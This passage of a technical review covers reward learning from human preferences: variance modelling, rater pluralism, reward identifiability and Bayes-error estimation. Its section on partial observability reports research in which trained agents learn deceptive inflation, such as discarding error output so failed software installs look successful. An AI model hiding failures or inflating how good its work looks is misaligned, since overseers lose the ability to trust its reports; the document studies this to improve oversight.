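Predicting a variance creates another problem, because choices between outputs can't determine the scale of the means and standard deviations. Suppose two outputs have mean values of 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. Under the normal model, people prefer the first 76% of the time. Means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10 give the same 76%. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged.

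Using the same multiplier for every prompt would not affect r² or any ranking. But evaluators usually compare answers to the same prompt, so the multiplier could differ between prompts without changing any predicted choice. Researchers therefore cannot tell from such comparisons whether people disagree more about the answers to one prompt than to another.

The proposed remedy is to add two absolute judgements, or anchors, such as whether an answer is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Under the normal model, the two anchor probabilities are enough to determine the mean and standard deviation for each answer. Suppose "acceptable" means a value above 0 and "good" means a value above 1. If an answer is judged acceptable 84% of the time and good 50% of the time, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If it is judged acceptable only 69% of the time and good 50% of the time, the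 mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

In tests with a small Llama model trained on MultiPref, predicting variance without anchors gave 73.2% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, compared with 71.7% for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Versions with anchors scored between 78.4% and 82.1%. But on PPE-P, a second benchmark, one anchored version scored 58.2%, below the ordinary model's 59.3%.

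These results do not show that the anchored models measured human disagreement correctly. The proof treats each anchor label as a draw from the range of values people place on an answer. In the experiments, an existing reward model or an AI judge scored each answer, and the researchers turned that score into two labels. The labels therefore contain no direct information about how much people differ. They do contain information about quality that the ordinary model did not receive, and this may explain part of the gain. Asking a sample of people for the two judgements would match the proof better.

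Anchors also cannot correct a distribution of the wrong shape. In the 60/40 example, B is worth 0 to most people and 10 to the rest, so its mean is 4, although nobody values it at 4. A normal model with the correct means and variances for A and B would predict that 25% of people choose A, although 60% actually do. Such divisions may be common, since *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that annotators' disagreement often falls into clusters or opposing camps instead of small fluctuations around a mean.

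### More labels from the same raters

If developers do record who gave each label, they can train a reward model that adapts to each person. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, studied how far such a model's results on its raters carry over to the wider population. Suppose m raters drawn at random give n labels each. For a given model, let W be the average variance of its loss within one person's labels, and V the variance between people's average losses. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between its average loss on the collected labels and its average loss across the population is at most roughly

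√(2 ln(2/δ) × (W/n + V) / m)

More labels per person reduce W/n but not V, so with a fixed number of raters the bound never reaches zero. If W and V are both 0.05 and losses run from 0 to 1, the full version of the bound is 0.075 at 95% confidence with 100 raters giving 100 labels each. Unlimited labels from the same 100 people would lower it only to 0.074. Spreading the original 10,000 labels over 10,000 people would lower it to 0.009. Barreto and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for a fixed set of raters, though recruiting more raters would reduce it.

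The bound is therefore lowest when every label comes from a different person, but it is then impossible to tell whether a split comes from opposing camps or from wavering. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the mix of preferences in a population, under certain assumptions about its structure. The dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) is a compromise, with 3,603 annotators in five countries and a median of 67 comparisons each. Its instructions asked annotators to follow their own opinion instead of an external rubric. InstructGPT, by comparison, relied on about 40 contractors.

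Barreto and colleagues tested an adaptive model on simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 features of an answer, such as its length or the number of adverbs. After seeing ten choices by a new user, the model correctly predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. The simulated users were perfectly consistent, so the Bayes error with the user known was zero, and the model's accuracy was about 30 percentage points below the maximum possible. Real people are inconsistent to varying degrees, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found no clear division between consistent and inconsistent annotators.

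### Choosing whose preferences count

A developer who knew everything about the evaluators would still have to decide what the reward model should represent. In the 60/40 example, the developer could follow the majority and choose A, or maximise average utility and choose B. Halpern and colleagues describe another choice, between an answer worth 2 to everyone and one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a developer who cares about equality would choose the first. Estimating the Bayes error does not show which rule is right, even when the evaluators' identities are known.

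Giving each person the answer they prefer avoids some of these conflicts. Barreto and colleagues consider a question where 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. Always giving the more popular answer leaves 49% of people dissatisfied, while giving each answer about half the time leaves everyone dissatisfied about half the time. A model that adapts to each user's preferences can do better than either. But this works best for matters of taste. When someone asks for help harming another person, the asker's preferences can't be the only ones that count.

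Another option is to keep the disagreement in the reward model. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a small set of reward functions that together reproduce how annotators split on each comparison, without using their identities. The 60/40 split might then become three functions that favour A and two that favour B. But if every annotator had been unsure, the five functions would misrepresent that uncertainty as disagreement between groups.

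Stable disagreement is not always worth preserving either. Saravanan and colleagues point out that people may differ consistently because they read the instructions differently, in which case clearer instructions would be better than a separate reward model for each group. Someone has to judge which differences are legitimate and whose choices to collect. In the college admissions example, recording each customer's income might bring the Bayes error close to zero, but the developers would still have to decide whether to mention the Pell Grant to a student whose income they did not know.

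## The view that some targets cannot be told apart by any amount of feedback

Even if all the people judging an AI system want the same thing, their choices may not reveal what it is, because two different targets can predict exactly the same choices. In that case, collecting more labels would not help. Whether this happens depends largely on how much the evaluators can see.

### When evaluators see everything

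Theorists usually study this question for a system that acts in several steps, such as an agent typing commands. Each step takes the system from one state to another and earns some reward, and the return is the total reward for the whole course of action. Evaluators compare two courses of action and choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with returns G in place of rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(G(A) − G(B))

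Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited choices of this kind determine the return of every possible course of action, apart from a constant added to all of them. This is because each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return. If evaluators choose A over B 73% of the time, A's return is higher by 1. If they choose B over C 88% of the time, B's return is higher by 2. If C's return is set to 0, B's is 2 and A's is 3.

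The proof depends on evaluators being inconsistent in exactly the way the formula describes. Perfectly consistent evaluators reveal only which outcomes are better, not by how much. They would make the same choices whether three outcomes had returns of 0, 1 and 10 or of 0, 9 and 10. Suppose a system can either take the middle outcome or gamble, with equal chances of the worst and the best. The gamble averages 5, which beats a middle outcome worth 1 but not one worth 9. Skalse and colleagues find that noiseless comparisons may therefore not be enough to work out the best behaviour when chance affects the results. So even when evaluators have a full view, a Bayes error of zero doesn't mean that the labels determine the target.

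### Potential shaping

Comparisons of whole courses of action reveal the total reward but not how it divides between steps. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0 for drafting a report and 10 for finishing it. Rewards of 4 for the draft and 6 for the finished report give the same total, so evaluators would make the same choices.

This is an example of potential shaping. The general recipe is to assign a number Φ to every state, with Φ = 0 wherever a task ends, and then change the reward for each step:

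new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. In the report example, γ is 1, and Φ is 4 once the draft exists and 0 otherwise. Each step subtracts what the previous step added for the state it reached, so over the whole course of action only −Φ(starting state) remains. If Φ is the same for every starting state, all returns shift by the same amount and no comparison can reveal the change. The change is also harmless because the same behaviour still has the highest return.

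Skalse and colleagues give an exact test for whether ambiguity is harmless for an intended use. It is harmless if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also lead to the same answer for that use. Comparisons of finished reports are therefore good enough for training an agent to write reports, but not for deciding how much a draft is worth by itself.

The intended use includes the environment in which the system will work. Comparisons provide no information about steps that are impossible in the training environment, so an agent that later encounters them has no guidance. Learning from an expert's behaviour can be worse. Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward may then be essentially arbitrary wherever the new environment responds differently to the same action.

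The added constant can also change which behaviour is best. People often compare short clips of equal length, and adding 2 to the reward for every step raises the return of all such clips equally. But suppose the task is to leave a maze, and each step gives a reward of -1. With the extra 2, each step earns 1, and the best plan is to stay in the maze forever. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an attempt to compensate for this by adding 50 pairs with synthetic labels to each dataset. The ambiguity also depends on how people judge a clip. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites work showing that rewards are easier to identify if people judge how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour, instead of adding up the rewards it contains.

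For language models, evaluators usually compare answers to the same prompt, so the rewards for each prompt include their own unknown constant. This constant doesn't matter if the system only has to choose between answers to one prompt. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that comparisons determine reward differences only for the kinds of output they cover.

### Choosing by appearances

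All these results assume that evaluators see the whole course of action. Lang and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, an evaluator sees an observation, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. The evaluator then works out the expected return under that belief and chooses by the same formula as before:

P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β × (expected return given o − expected return given o′))

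The number β measures how sensitive choices are to differences in value.

Standard training ignores the evaluator's uncertainty and treats each choice as a judgment of what actually happened. With unlimited data, the reward model therefore learns how good each course of action looks. A sound boiler repair and an invoice for a pump that nobody fitted get the same score if they look the same to the evaluator. A system trained on these scores learns to look good, and Lang and colleagues show two ways this can go wrong.

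In deceptive inflation, the system looks better than the best possible system would and also makes evaluators overestimate it more. In overjustification, the system gives up some real value so that evaluators underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly hour with an advisor reporting last week's work, when fifteen minutes would be enough. The advisor ends up better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

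They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, a system that is best by appearances but not in fact must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The comparison is with a system that is best in fact but not by appearances. The result also covers direct preference optimization.

Evaluators would avoid these errors on average if they knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly about what they saw. For example, an evaluator who knew that an agent hides every failure, and how often it fails, would discount its clean logs by the right amount. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

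### What remains when the developer knows the beliefs

A developer could do better by interpreting each choice in light of what the evaluator believed. If evaluators praise a log because they think the software works, the developer should treat the praise as a preference for working software. Lang and colleagues ask how much a developer could learn this way from unlimited choices, knowing exactly what the evaluators believed.

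The answer uses two matrices. The belief matrix B has a row for each observation and a column for each possible course of action. Each entry is the probability that evaluators assign to that course of action after seeing that observation. Multiplying B by the list of true returns gives the expected return for each observation. The evaluators' choices depend only on these expected returns.

The matrix Γ turns rewards for individual states into returns for courses of action by adding up the rewards of the states each one passes through. Not every list of returns can arise this way. Without discounting, for example, two courses of action that pass through the same states in a different order must have the same return.

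Two sets then matter. The kernel of B, written ker B, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under each of the evaluators' beliefs. The image of Γ, written im Γ, contains every list of returns that some set of rewards could produce. Lang and colleagues prove that another return function G̃ gives the same choice probabilities as the true one, G, exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ belongs to both sets. The return ambiguity is therefore ker B ∩ im Γ, the overlap between them.

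The proof extends the argument for full observation. Equal choice probabilities imply equal differences in expected return, so the expected returns under G̃ and G can differ only by a constant. Once that constant is subtracted, the remaining change averages to zero under every belief, so it is in ker B. It is also in im Γ, because both return functions come from rewards. Conversely, adding a change that averages to zero under every belief does not affect expected returns, and therefore does not affect choices.

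If an observation could have come from any of k courses of action, the choices determine only one weighted average of the k returns. That leaves k − 1 numbers free, unless the structure of the rewards constrains them. When an AI system gives a single answer and the reward model scores it as a whole, there is no such structure, because each answer is its own course of action. Γ then has no effect, and the ambiguity is all of ker B.

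Noisy observations are a less serious problem than observations that make different outcomes look identical. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, evaluators mistake each of two actions for the other a third of the time. Despite these errors, an unlimited number of their choices would determine the returns, because the two observations lead to different beliefs.

### Three outcomes that look like two

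A small example shows how much the choices can leave open. An agent's attempt to install some software can end in success, in a hidden failure or in no attempt at all, with returns of 10, −10 and 0. A success and a hidden failure produce the same log. Evaluators who see that log believe that success is 90% likely, and they can always recognise when the agent made no attempt. The belief matrix is:

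| What evaluators see | Success | Hidden failure | No attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent success | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| No attempt | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The expected return of an apparent success is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8, compared with 0 for no attempt.

A change of x to the return of success and y to that of hidden failure goes unnoticed if 0.9x + 0.1y = 0. The return for no attempt can't change, apart from the constant added to everything. So the changes that evaluators' choices can't reveal are t × (−1, 9, 0), for any number t:

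| t | Success | Hidden failure | No attempt | Expected return of an apparent success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the truth) | 10 | −10 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 9 | −1 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 17 | 0 | 8 |

At t = 2, a hidden failure is worth as much as a success, and at t = 3 it is worth more. Every row of the table predicts the same choices, so a developer could not tell which row was true even with unlimited labels and exact knowledge of the evaluators' beliefs. Relabelling some pairs with evaluators who can check whether the software works would show which row is true.

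Standard training would give both successes and hidden failures a score of 8. Modelling the beliefs correctly rules out many wrong answers, but it doesn't guarantee a better result. Lang and colleagues describe a similar case with three actions, two of which look alike and are equally bad. Standard training correctly favours the third action. A developer who models the beliefs correctly could still settle on returns that fit every choice and make one of the bad actions look best. How much harm such an error would do depends on what the trained system can do.

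### Why the Bayes error misses the ambiguity

With β = 1, evaluators in this example choose an apparent success over no attempt with probability σ(8), or about 99.97%, so the Bayes error on such pairs is about 0.03%. The labels are almost perfect by that measure, but they do not determine whether a hidden failure is a disaster or as good as a success.

Even an exact estimate of the Bayes error would not reveal the problem, because the Bayes error depends only on the soft labels and on how often each pair comes up. All the return functions in the ambiguity give the same soft labels, and therefore the same Bayes error. The disagreement rate is also identical for all of them, as is any other quantity calculated from the choices alone. This follows directly from the theorem, although Lang and colleagues do not discuss the Bayes error.

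Some pairs would compare a success with a hidden failure. The evaluators would see two identical logs and choose at random, so the Bayes error on these pairs would be 50%. It would be 50% whatever a hidden failure was worth, so a developer could not use it to work out that value. A developer might even take the even split as evidence that the two outcomes are equally good.

A high Bayes error doesn't mean that the target is ambiguous. The next table gives the Bayes error for comparisons between a success and no attempt. In the last row, all returns are a hundred times smaller.

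| Returns | Evaluators see everything | Success and hidden failure look alike |
|---|---|---|
| 10, −10, 0 | 0.005%, target determined | 0.03%, target undetermined |
| 0.1, −0.1, 0 | 47.5%, target determined | 48.0%, target undetermined |

The error varies greatly between rows, because people waver more when less is at stake. It hardly varies between columns, even though the columns differ in whether enough data could identify the target.

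Extra inputs to the reward model can help when evaluators have different aims, but they would not help here. Adding a record of which installations really failed would not change the Bayes error. The evaluators did not know which ones had failed, so given the log, their choices do not depend on the actual failures.

### Two software installations

Lang and colleagues give two longer examples in which an agent runs commands and evaluators see only the log. In one, the agent installs graphics drivers and then may try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general calculations on graphics chips. The agent can log errors normally or add an instruction that discards them. If the log shows only the driver installation, the agent may have stopped there or hidden a failed attempt to install CUDA.

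The agent's return is 1 if it stops after the drivers, 11 if it installs CUDA successfully, −4 if it fails visibly and −5 if it hides the failure. If evaluators think a silent log hides a failure with probability p, and otherwise means the agent stopped after the drivers, they expect a return of 1 − 6p. This is better than the −4 of a visible failure when p is below 5/6. Standard training therefore teaches the agent to discard errors unless evaluators are at least 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure.

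Using the evaluators' beliefs does not solve this problem, because the example contains a return ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was discarding errors. From the evaluators' choices, a developer can learn only the average return of these two kinds of success, weighted by how likely evaluators think each one is. If they think both are equally likely, the developer could add any amount to the return of success with errors discarded and subtract the same amount from the return of success with normal logging, without changing the predicted choices. When CUDA installs successfully half the time, the true average returns are 3.5 with normal logging and 3 with errors discarded. Shifting the two success returns by slightly more than 0.5 in opposite directions makes discarding errors the better policy.

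In the other example, the agent installs Python and then may install NumPy, a numerical library. Normal logging records only errors, so a silent log could mean that NumPy installed correctly or that the agent skipped it. The agent can also produce a detailed log, which proves the installation worked but which evaluators dislike reading. With standard training, evaluators who trust silent logs teach the agent to skip NumPy, while suspicious evaluators teach it to produce the detailed log.

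Here the return ambiguity disappears, although evaluators still can't tell the two silent cases apart. The developer can work out the value of installing Python from clear logs, by subtracting the return for a visible NumPy failure without Python from the return for one with Python. Adding this value to the return for doing nothing gives the return for stopping after Python. Suppose evaluators are 90% sure that a silent log means NumPy is installed, and their choices imply that such a log is worth 4.5 more than stopping after Python. NumPy must then be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5.

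This calculation relies on Γ, so it assumes that rewards belong to individual states and add up. If evaluators valued Python less when a NumPy installation had failed, the subtraction would give the wrong answer.

Lang and colleagues tested both examples in simulation. They generated the choice probabilities of an artificial evaluator for all 28 pairs of courses of action and gave the learning algorithm that evaluator's exact beliefs. They ran each training process ten times, and all ten runs gave the same behaviour.

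| Task and chance of success | Belief about a silent log | Standard training | Training with known beliefs | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Discard errors | Discard errors | Log normally |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Log normally | Stop after drivers | Stop after drivers |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% installed | Skip NumPy | Log normally | Log normally |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% installed | Detailed log | Log normally | Log normally |

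Using the beliefs led to the best behaviour in three of the four cases, while standard training failed in all four. But the return ambiguity was present in both CUDA cases, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in one of them to luck. Only the two NumPy cases show the method working for the reason the theorem gives. The experiment also provides little evidence about real evaluators, whose beliefs no developer knows exactly.

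### When beliefs differ between observations

Evaluators' beliefs can also remove the ambiguity if they vary in the right way. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, two hidden states look identical but tend to last for different lengths of time. After a short delay, evaluators might believe the state was X with probability 0.2 and Y with probability 0.8, and after a long delay they might think both equally likely. Adding x to the reward for X and y to the reward for Y would leave their choices unchanged only if 0.2x + 0.8y = 0 and 0.5x + 0.5y = 0. Both equations hold only when x and y are zero, so the choices determine the rewards.

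*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives a more general condition. Lang and Forré replace beliefs about entire sequences of states, which nobody could hold for a complex task, with beliefs about features, such as whether a piece of software works. The return is the sum of each feature's value times its strength. They prove that the ambiguity vanishes if the true features of every course of action are a weighted sum, across all the observations, of the features that evaluators believe they see.

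The three-outcome example fails this condition, but a small addition fixes it. Suppose that in some pairs evaluators can watch the installed software run, and that they value a confirmed success the same as an unconfirmed one. They would choose a confirmed success over an apparent one 88% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 2 in expected return. Since they think an apparent success has a 10% chance of being a hidden failure, a hidden failure must be worth 2 / 0.1 = 20 less than a success. The developer has then learned the correct difference from people who never knowingly saw a hidden failure.

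However, the answer depends heavily on the 10% figure. A developer who assumed 12% would calculate a gap of 16.7 instead of 20. One who assumed 20% would calculate a gap of 10, and a hidden failure would seem no worse than making no attempt.

Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, provided that there is no ambiguity under the true beliefs. If the assumed belief matrix differs from the true one by at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, then

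size of the error in G ≤ ρ × (size of G) × Q

The number Q grows quickly as the beliefs come closer to leaving some returns undetermined. The same kind of bound limits the error in the estimated average return of any system.

The guarantee is weak in the example with confirmed successes, if one applies the same proof to returns that treat both kinds of success as equal. It covers only errors of up to about 0.1 percentage points in the assumed 10%. Even at that size, the bound allows an error of more than 9,000 in the returns, although the actual error in the gap would be about 0.2. The theorem shows that a very small error doesn't make the inference fail, but a developer could not use this bound to decide whether an estimate of the beliefs was good enough. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a related problem, in which the learning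 system is unsure of the hidden state, and finds that errors in the system's beliefs also carry through to the learned reward.

### What the theorem assumes about evaluators

The theorem gives the ambiguity for a developer who knows the evaluators' beliefs, but in practice the developer would have to estimate them, which is a separate problem. The basic version also requires the developer to know what the evaluators saw. Lang and colleagues extend it to some cases where the developer is unsure of this but can still work out the choice probabilities for each pair of observations.

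This view also assumes a single evaluator with fixed aims and beliefs. Lang and colleagues suggest that this may be reasonable when all evaluators follow the same written policy. When evaluators differ in their beliefs and aims, the share choosing each output reflects a mixture of them, which a single belief matrix no longer describes.

Finally, evaluators must choose according to the Boltzmann formula, as if they had calculated an expected return. Lang and colleagues accept that real people don't do this, and they regard the assumption as optimistic and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. The formula also fixes how noisy choices are. If β is unknown but the same for every pair, the developer can't determine the scale of the returns, though their order is unaffected. If β varies from pair to pair, even the order may be impossible to recover.

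Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studies that possibility. Evaluators may have all the relevant information in front of them but miss some of it, especially when checking it takes effort. In Xing's model, the probability of choosing A over B is

σ(default + attention × difference in value)

The default covers habits such as favouring longer answers. Attention is low when the difference that matters is hard to notice.

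Suppose evaluators choose A over B 55% of the time, so that the expression in brackets equals 0.2. A might be better by 0.2, with attention of 1 and no default. A might also be better by 4, with attention of 0.05 and no default. Or B might be better by 4, with attention of 0.05 and a default of 0.4 in favour of A. Xing proves that comparisons alone can't separate these explanations, because for any proposed values and levels of attention, some set of defaults fits the choices exactly. An almost even split may therefore mean that two answers are equally good, or that one contains a serious fault that few people noticed.

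Even if the default is known to be zero, lower attention means that more labels are needed to tell which answer is better. The number grows with 1/(attention × difference)², so halving the attention quadruples it.

Uneven attention can also mislead a standard reward model even when the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, A is better than B, and B is better than C. Evaluators choose A over B and A over C about 60% of the time, but they choose B over C 88% of the time because the difference between B and C is easier to see. Standard training ranks B first because it follows the Borda count, and B's two winning rates add up to 1.28 while A's add up to 1.20.

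Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The votes contained cycles of preference larger than sampling error would explain. Uneven attention would produce such cycles, but so would voters with different aims, and the votes alone do not show which caused them.

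## Whether the Bayes error can be estimated reliably on real data

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair. The soft-label estimator always gives zero on such data, so a developer who can't afford repeated labels has to rely on the labels of other pairs or on a trained model's probabilities.

Statisticians have spent about half a century developing methods that need only one label per item. They designed these methods for classification in general. To apply them to preference data, one can treat a prompt with two outputs as the input and use a language model to turn it into a list of numbers called an embedding.

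### Borrowing labels from similar pairs

The simplest method compares each pair's label with the label of the most similar other pair in the dataset. If the two pairs were identical, the share of mismatched labels would estimate the disagreement rate, and the Cover–Hart inequality would convert that rate into a range for the Bayes error.

Real neighbours are never identical, and the differences usually raise the estimate. Suppose 90% of evaluators prefer the first output of one pair and 60% prefer the first output of its nearest neighbour. Their labels mismatch with probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42. Two evaluators judging the same pair would disagree 18% of the time on the first pair and 48% on the second, or 33% on average. If the neighbours were unrelated, half the labels would mismatch, and even the lower Cover–Hart limit would be 50%.

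The method therefore needs η to change gradually, so that pairs with similar embeddings get similar judgements. Preference data can violate this. For example, changing one character in a program may break it and reverse people's choice while barely moving the embedding.

Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML*, built a tool called Snoopy on this method. A developer supplies a dataset and a target accuracy, and Snoopy reports whether the target is realistic, though Renggli and colleagues warn that its answer can be wrong. Snoopy finds nearest neighbours in many embeddings, calculates the Cover–Hart lower bound for each, and keeps the smallest, since a poor embedding tends to make the error look too high.

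They also cite a theorem on how quickly such methods improve. It covers a rule that takes a vote among the k nearest of n labelled examples. The gap between this rule's error and the Bayes error is at most a constant times

1/√k + L(k/n)^(1/d) + B^(1/4)

The first term reflects the noise in a vote among only k neighbours. In the second, d is the number of dimensions in the embedding, and L limits how fast the predicted probability can change from one point to another. With ten dimensions, halving this term takes 1,024 times as many examples. Embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, although the data may vary in far fewer directions. The last term depends on B, the average squared difference between η and its closest approximation by a gradually changing function of the embedding. More data does not reduce B, and a developer who doesn't know η can't measure B directly.

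### Densities, trees and flows

Kernel density estimation works out how common each kind of input is within each class by placing a small bump over every example and adding the bumps up. If the resulting density at some point is 0.3 for "first output preferred" and 0.1 for "second output preferred", and the two classes are equally common, then η there is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. The method assumes that the true densities are smooth. The user must also choose the width of the bumps, and the right width depends on the unknown densities.

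*Learning to Bound the Multi-class Bayes Error* (Sekeh, Oselio and Hero, 2018) bounds the Bayes error without estimating densities. The method joins all the examples into a minimum spanning tree, the network of lines with the smallest total length that connects every point, and counts the lines that join examples with different labels. This count estimates the Henze–Penrose divergence, a measure of how far apart the two classes are, which gives upper and lower limits on the Bayes error.

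With two classes, these limits match the Cover–Hart limits. As the data grow, the share of the tree's lines that join points with different labels approaches the disagreement rate. The tree therefore also relies on neighbours' labels, and it has the same problem when neighbours are too far apart. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026) note in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* that methods using inputs and labels often assume upper or lower bounds on the density of the inputs, or a limit on how fast it changes.

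A normalizing flow is a neural network that learns a reversible transformation from complicated data to a simple distribution. Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, train one that turns every class into a Gaussian of the same shape. The transformation leaves the Bayes error unchanged because it is reversible and so loses no information. The Bayes error of these Gaussians can be calculated accurately. For example, it is 15.9% for two equally common classes whose centres are two standard deviations apart.

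The calculation is exact for the distribution the flow has learned, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how closely that distribution matches the real one. Theisen and colleagues had no obvious way to check how close their estimates were to the true Bayes error. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, they estimated a Bayes error of 2.46%, although the best published model had an error of 0.3%. Their estimate was higher than the best model's error on six of 11 image datasets, which should not happen except through sampling error. They also knew of little work using flows to model classes of text accurately.

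### What is impossible without assumptions

All of these methods need some assumption about the data, and any other method would too. *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation* (Antos, Devroye and Györfi, 1999) proves that no estimator has a guaranteed rate of convergence for all distributions. For any method of estimating the Bayes error from n labelled examples, and any sequence of positive numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, … that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution for which the method's average error is at least aₙ for infinitely many n. For example, no method can guarantee for every distribution that its average error will eventually stay below 1/log₁₀(n), which is 0.17 for a million examples and 0.11 for a billion.

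When no preference pair is labelled twice, estimating the Bayes error requires an assumption about how judgements of different pairs are related. Suppose there are a trillion possible pairs, all equally likely to come up. A sample of 10,000 has only about a 0.005% chance of containing the same pair twice. If everybody agrees on every pair, but the answers follow no pattern from one pair to the next, the Bayes error is zero. If everybody tosses a coin, it is 50%. Without repeated pairs, the labels look the same in both cases. Assuming that similar pairs get similar judgements rules out the first case, but the sample can't show that the assumption is true.

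The theorem still allows estimators that converge to the Bayes error for every distribution, but nobody can say in advance how much data they will need. Convergence rates can be guaranteed for data that meet stated conditions, such as a limit on how quickly η changes, and an estimator can still do well on particular datasets.

Single labels can still give a guaranteed upper limit on the Bayes error, because any model's error on new labels provides one. A lower limit is harder to get, and a developer needs one to say that no better reward model is possible.

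The theorem concerns samples with one label per example, so a second label on each pair overcomes this problem. If 1,000 randomly chosen pairs each get two independent labels, the observed disagreement rate is within 4.3 points of the true rate at 95% confidence, however the data are distributed. The Cover–Hart inequality then gives a range for the Bayes error. Without further assumptions, the lower end of that range can't be obtained from single labels, however many are collected.

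### Simulations with a known answer

Theory can't establish how well the estimators work in practice, so researchers have tested them on artificial data with a known Bayes error. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2025) compared nearest-neighbour, spanning-tree and kernel density estimators on four arrangements of two classes. The easiest had a single cloud of points for each class, while in the hardest the classes alternated in layers like the rings of a target. The researchers ran about 2,500 simulations for each combination of arrangement, sample size and number of features, with true errors spread evenly from 1% to 49%.

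Wheat and colleagues wanted 95% of an estimator's errors to fall within a range less than five percentage points wide. The following ranges are for 2,500 examples per class and the best estimator in each case, leaving out a classifier they included only for comparison.

| Arrangement | 2 features | 4 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cloud against another | 2.5 points | 2.7 points | 4.9 points |
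| Interleaved clusters | 2.5 points | 2.7 points | 5.3 points |
| Clusters and a sphere | 2.6 points | 2.7 points | 6.3 points |
| Rings of a target | 2.6 points | 4.8 points | 12.1 points |

Nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate overall, but no estimator met all the researchers' requirements. The researchers recommend at least 1,000 examples per class, even with two features.

Kernel density estimation did much worse. On the interleaved clusters with ten features, the best version had a root-mean-square error of 28 points. An estimator that always returned zero would have done about as badly, and one that always returned 25% would have halved the error. Wheat and colleagues explain that each example adds to the estimated density of its own class at its own location, so the method overestimates the probability that the example belongs to that class. Unlike distant neighbours, this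 makes the Bayes error look too low, and a developer might spend money on trying to achieve an improvement that isn't possible.

The table also overstates how accurate the estimators would be in practice, because the researchers could pick the best one by comparing each with the true Bayes error. With few features, the best choice was usually the nearest-neighbour error. With more features, it was often the lower limit derived from that error, or the midpoint between the two. The number of features at which the best choice changed varied between arrangements, so a developer with real data would not know which version to report. However, every feature in these simulations helped to separate the classes. Real embeddings contain many features that carry little information, and removing them could make the problem easier.

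### Testing an estimator when nobody knows the answer

The Bayes error of a real dataset is unknown, but we can know how it should change when some labels are randomized. The FeeBee test, from *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021), replaces a share ρ of the labels with random ones and checks whether the estimate rises by the right amount.

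With two classes, a pair's soft label becomes (1 − ρ)η + ρ/2, since a random label favours each output half the time. The error on the pair becomes (1 − ρ) × min(η, 1 − η) + ρ/2. Averaging over all pairs moves the Bayes error from β to

(1 − ρ)β + ρ/2 = β + ρ(1/2 − β)

If β is 20%, replacing half the labels raises it to 35%. Replacing all of them raises it to 50%, whatever it was before.

Since β is unknown, FeeBee bounds it between zero and s, the error of the best existing model. After the replacement, the Bayes error must therefore lie between ρ/2 and s + ρ(1/2 − s). An estimator's score measures how far its estimates fall outside this band as ρ goes from 0 to 1. A perfect score is 0, and random guessing scores about 1.

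Renggli and colleagues tested existing estimators on three image datasets and three text datasets. Nearest-neighbour and spanning-tree methods gave the best lower limits on the Bayes error, but no method was consistently best for upper limits. Results were worse on text. The best lower-limit score was 0.03 on CIFAR-10 but 0.29 on SST2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Even these scores come from choosing the embedding and settings that worked best in the test. Better embeddings should help, since most of the loss for the leading methods came from estimates that were too high.

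FeeBee also needs an existing model with low error. On Yelp reviews, where the best model had an error of 27.8%, a nearest-neighbour method got a perfect score of 0.00 for its lower limit although it clearly had trouble following the rising error. This is a serious limitation for preference data. If the best reward model is wrong on 28% of pairs, an estimator that starts at 5% and one that starts at 25% can both stay inside the band throughout. FeeBee could not show which was closer to the truth, yet a developer would have reason to keep improving the model under the first estimate and to stop under the second.

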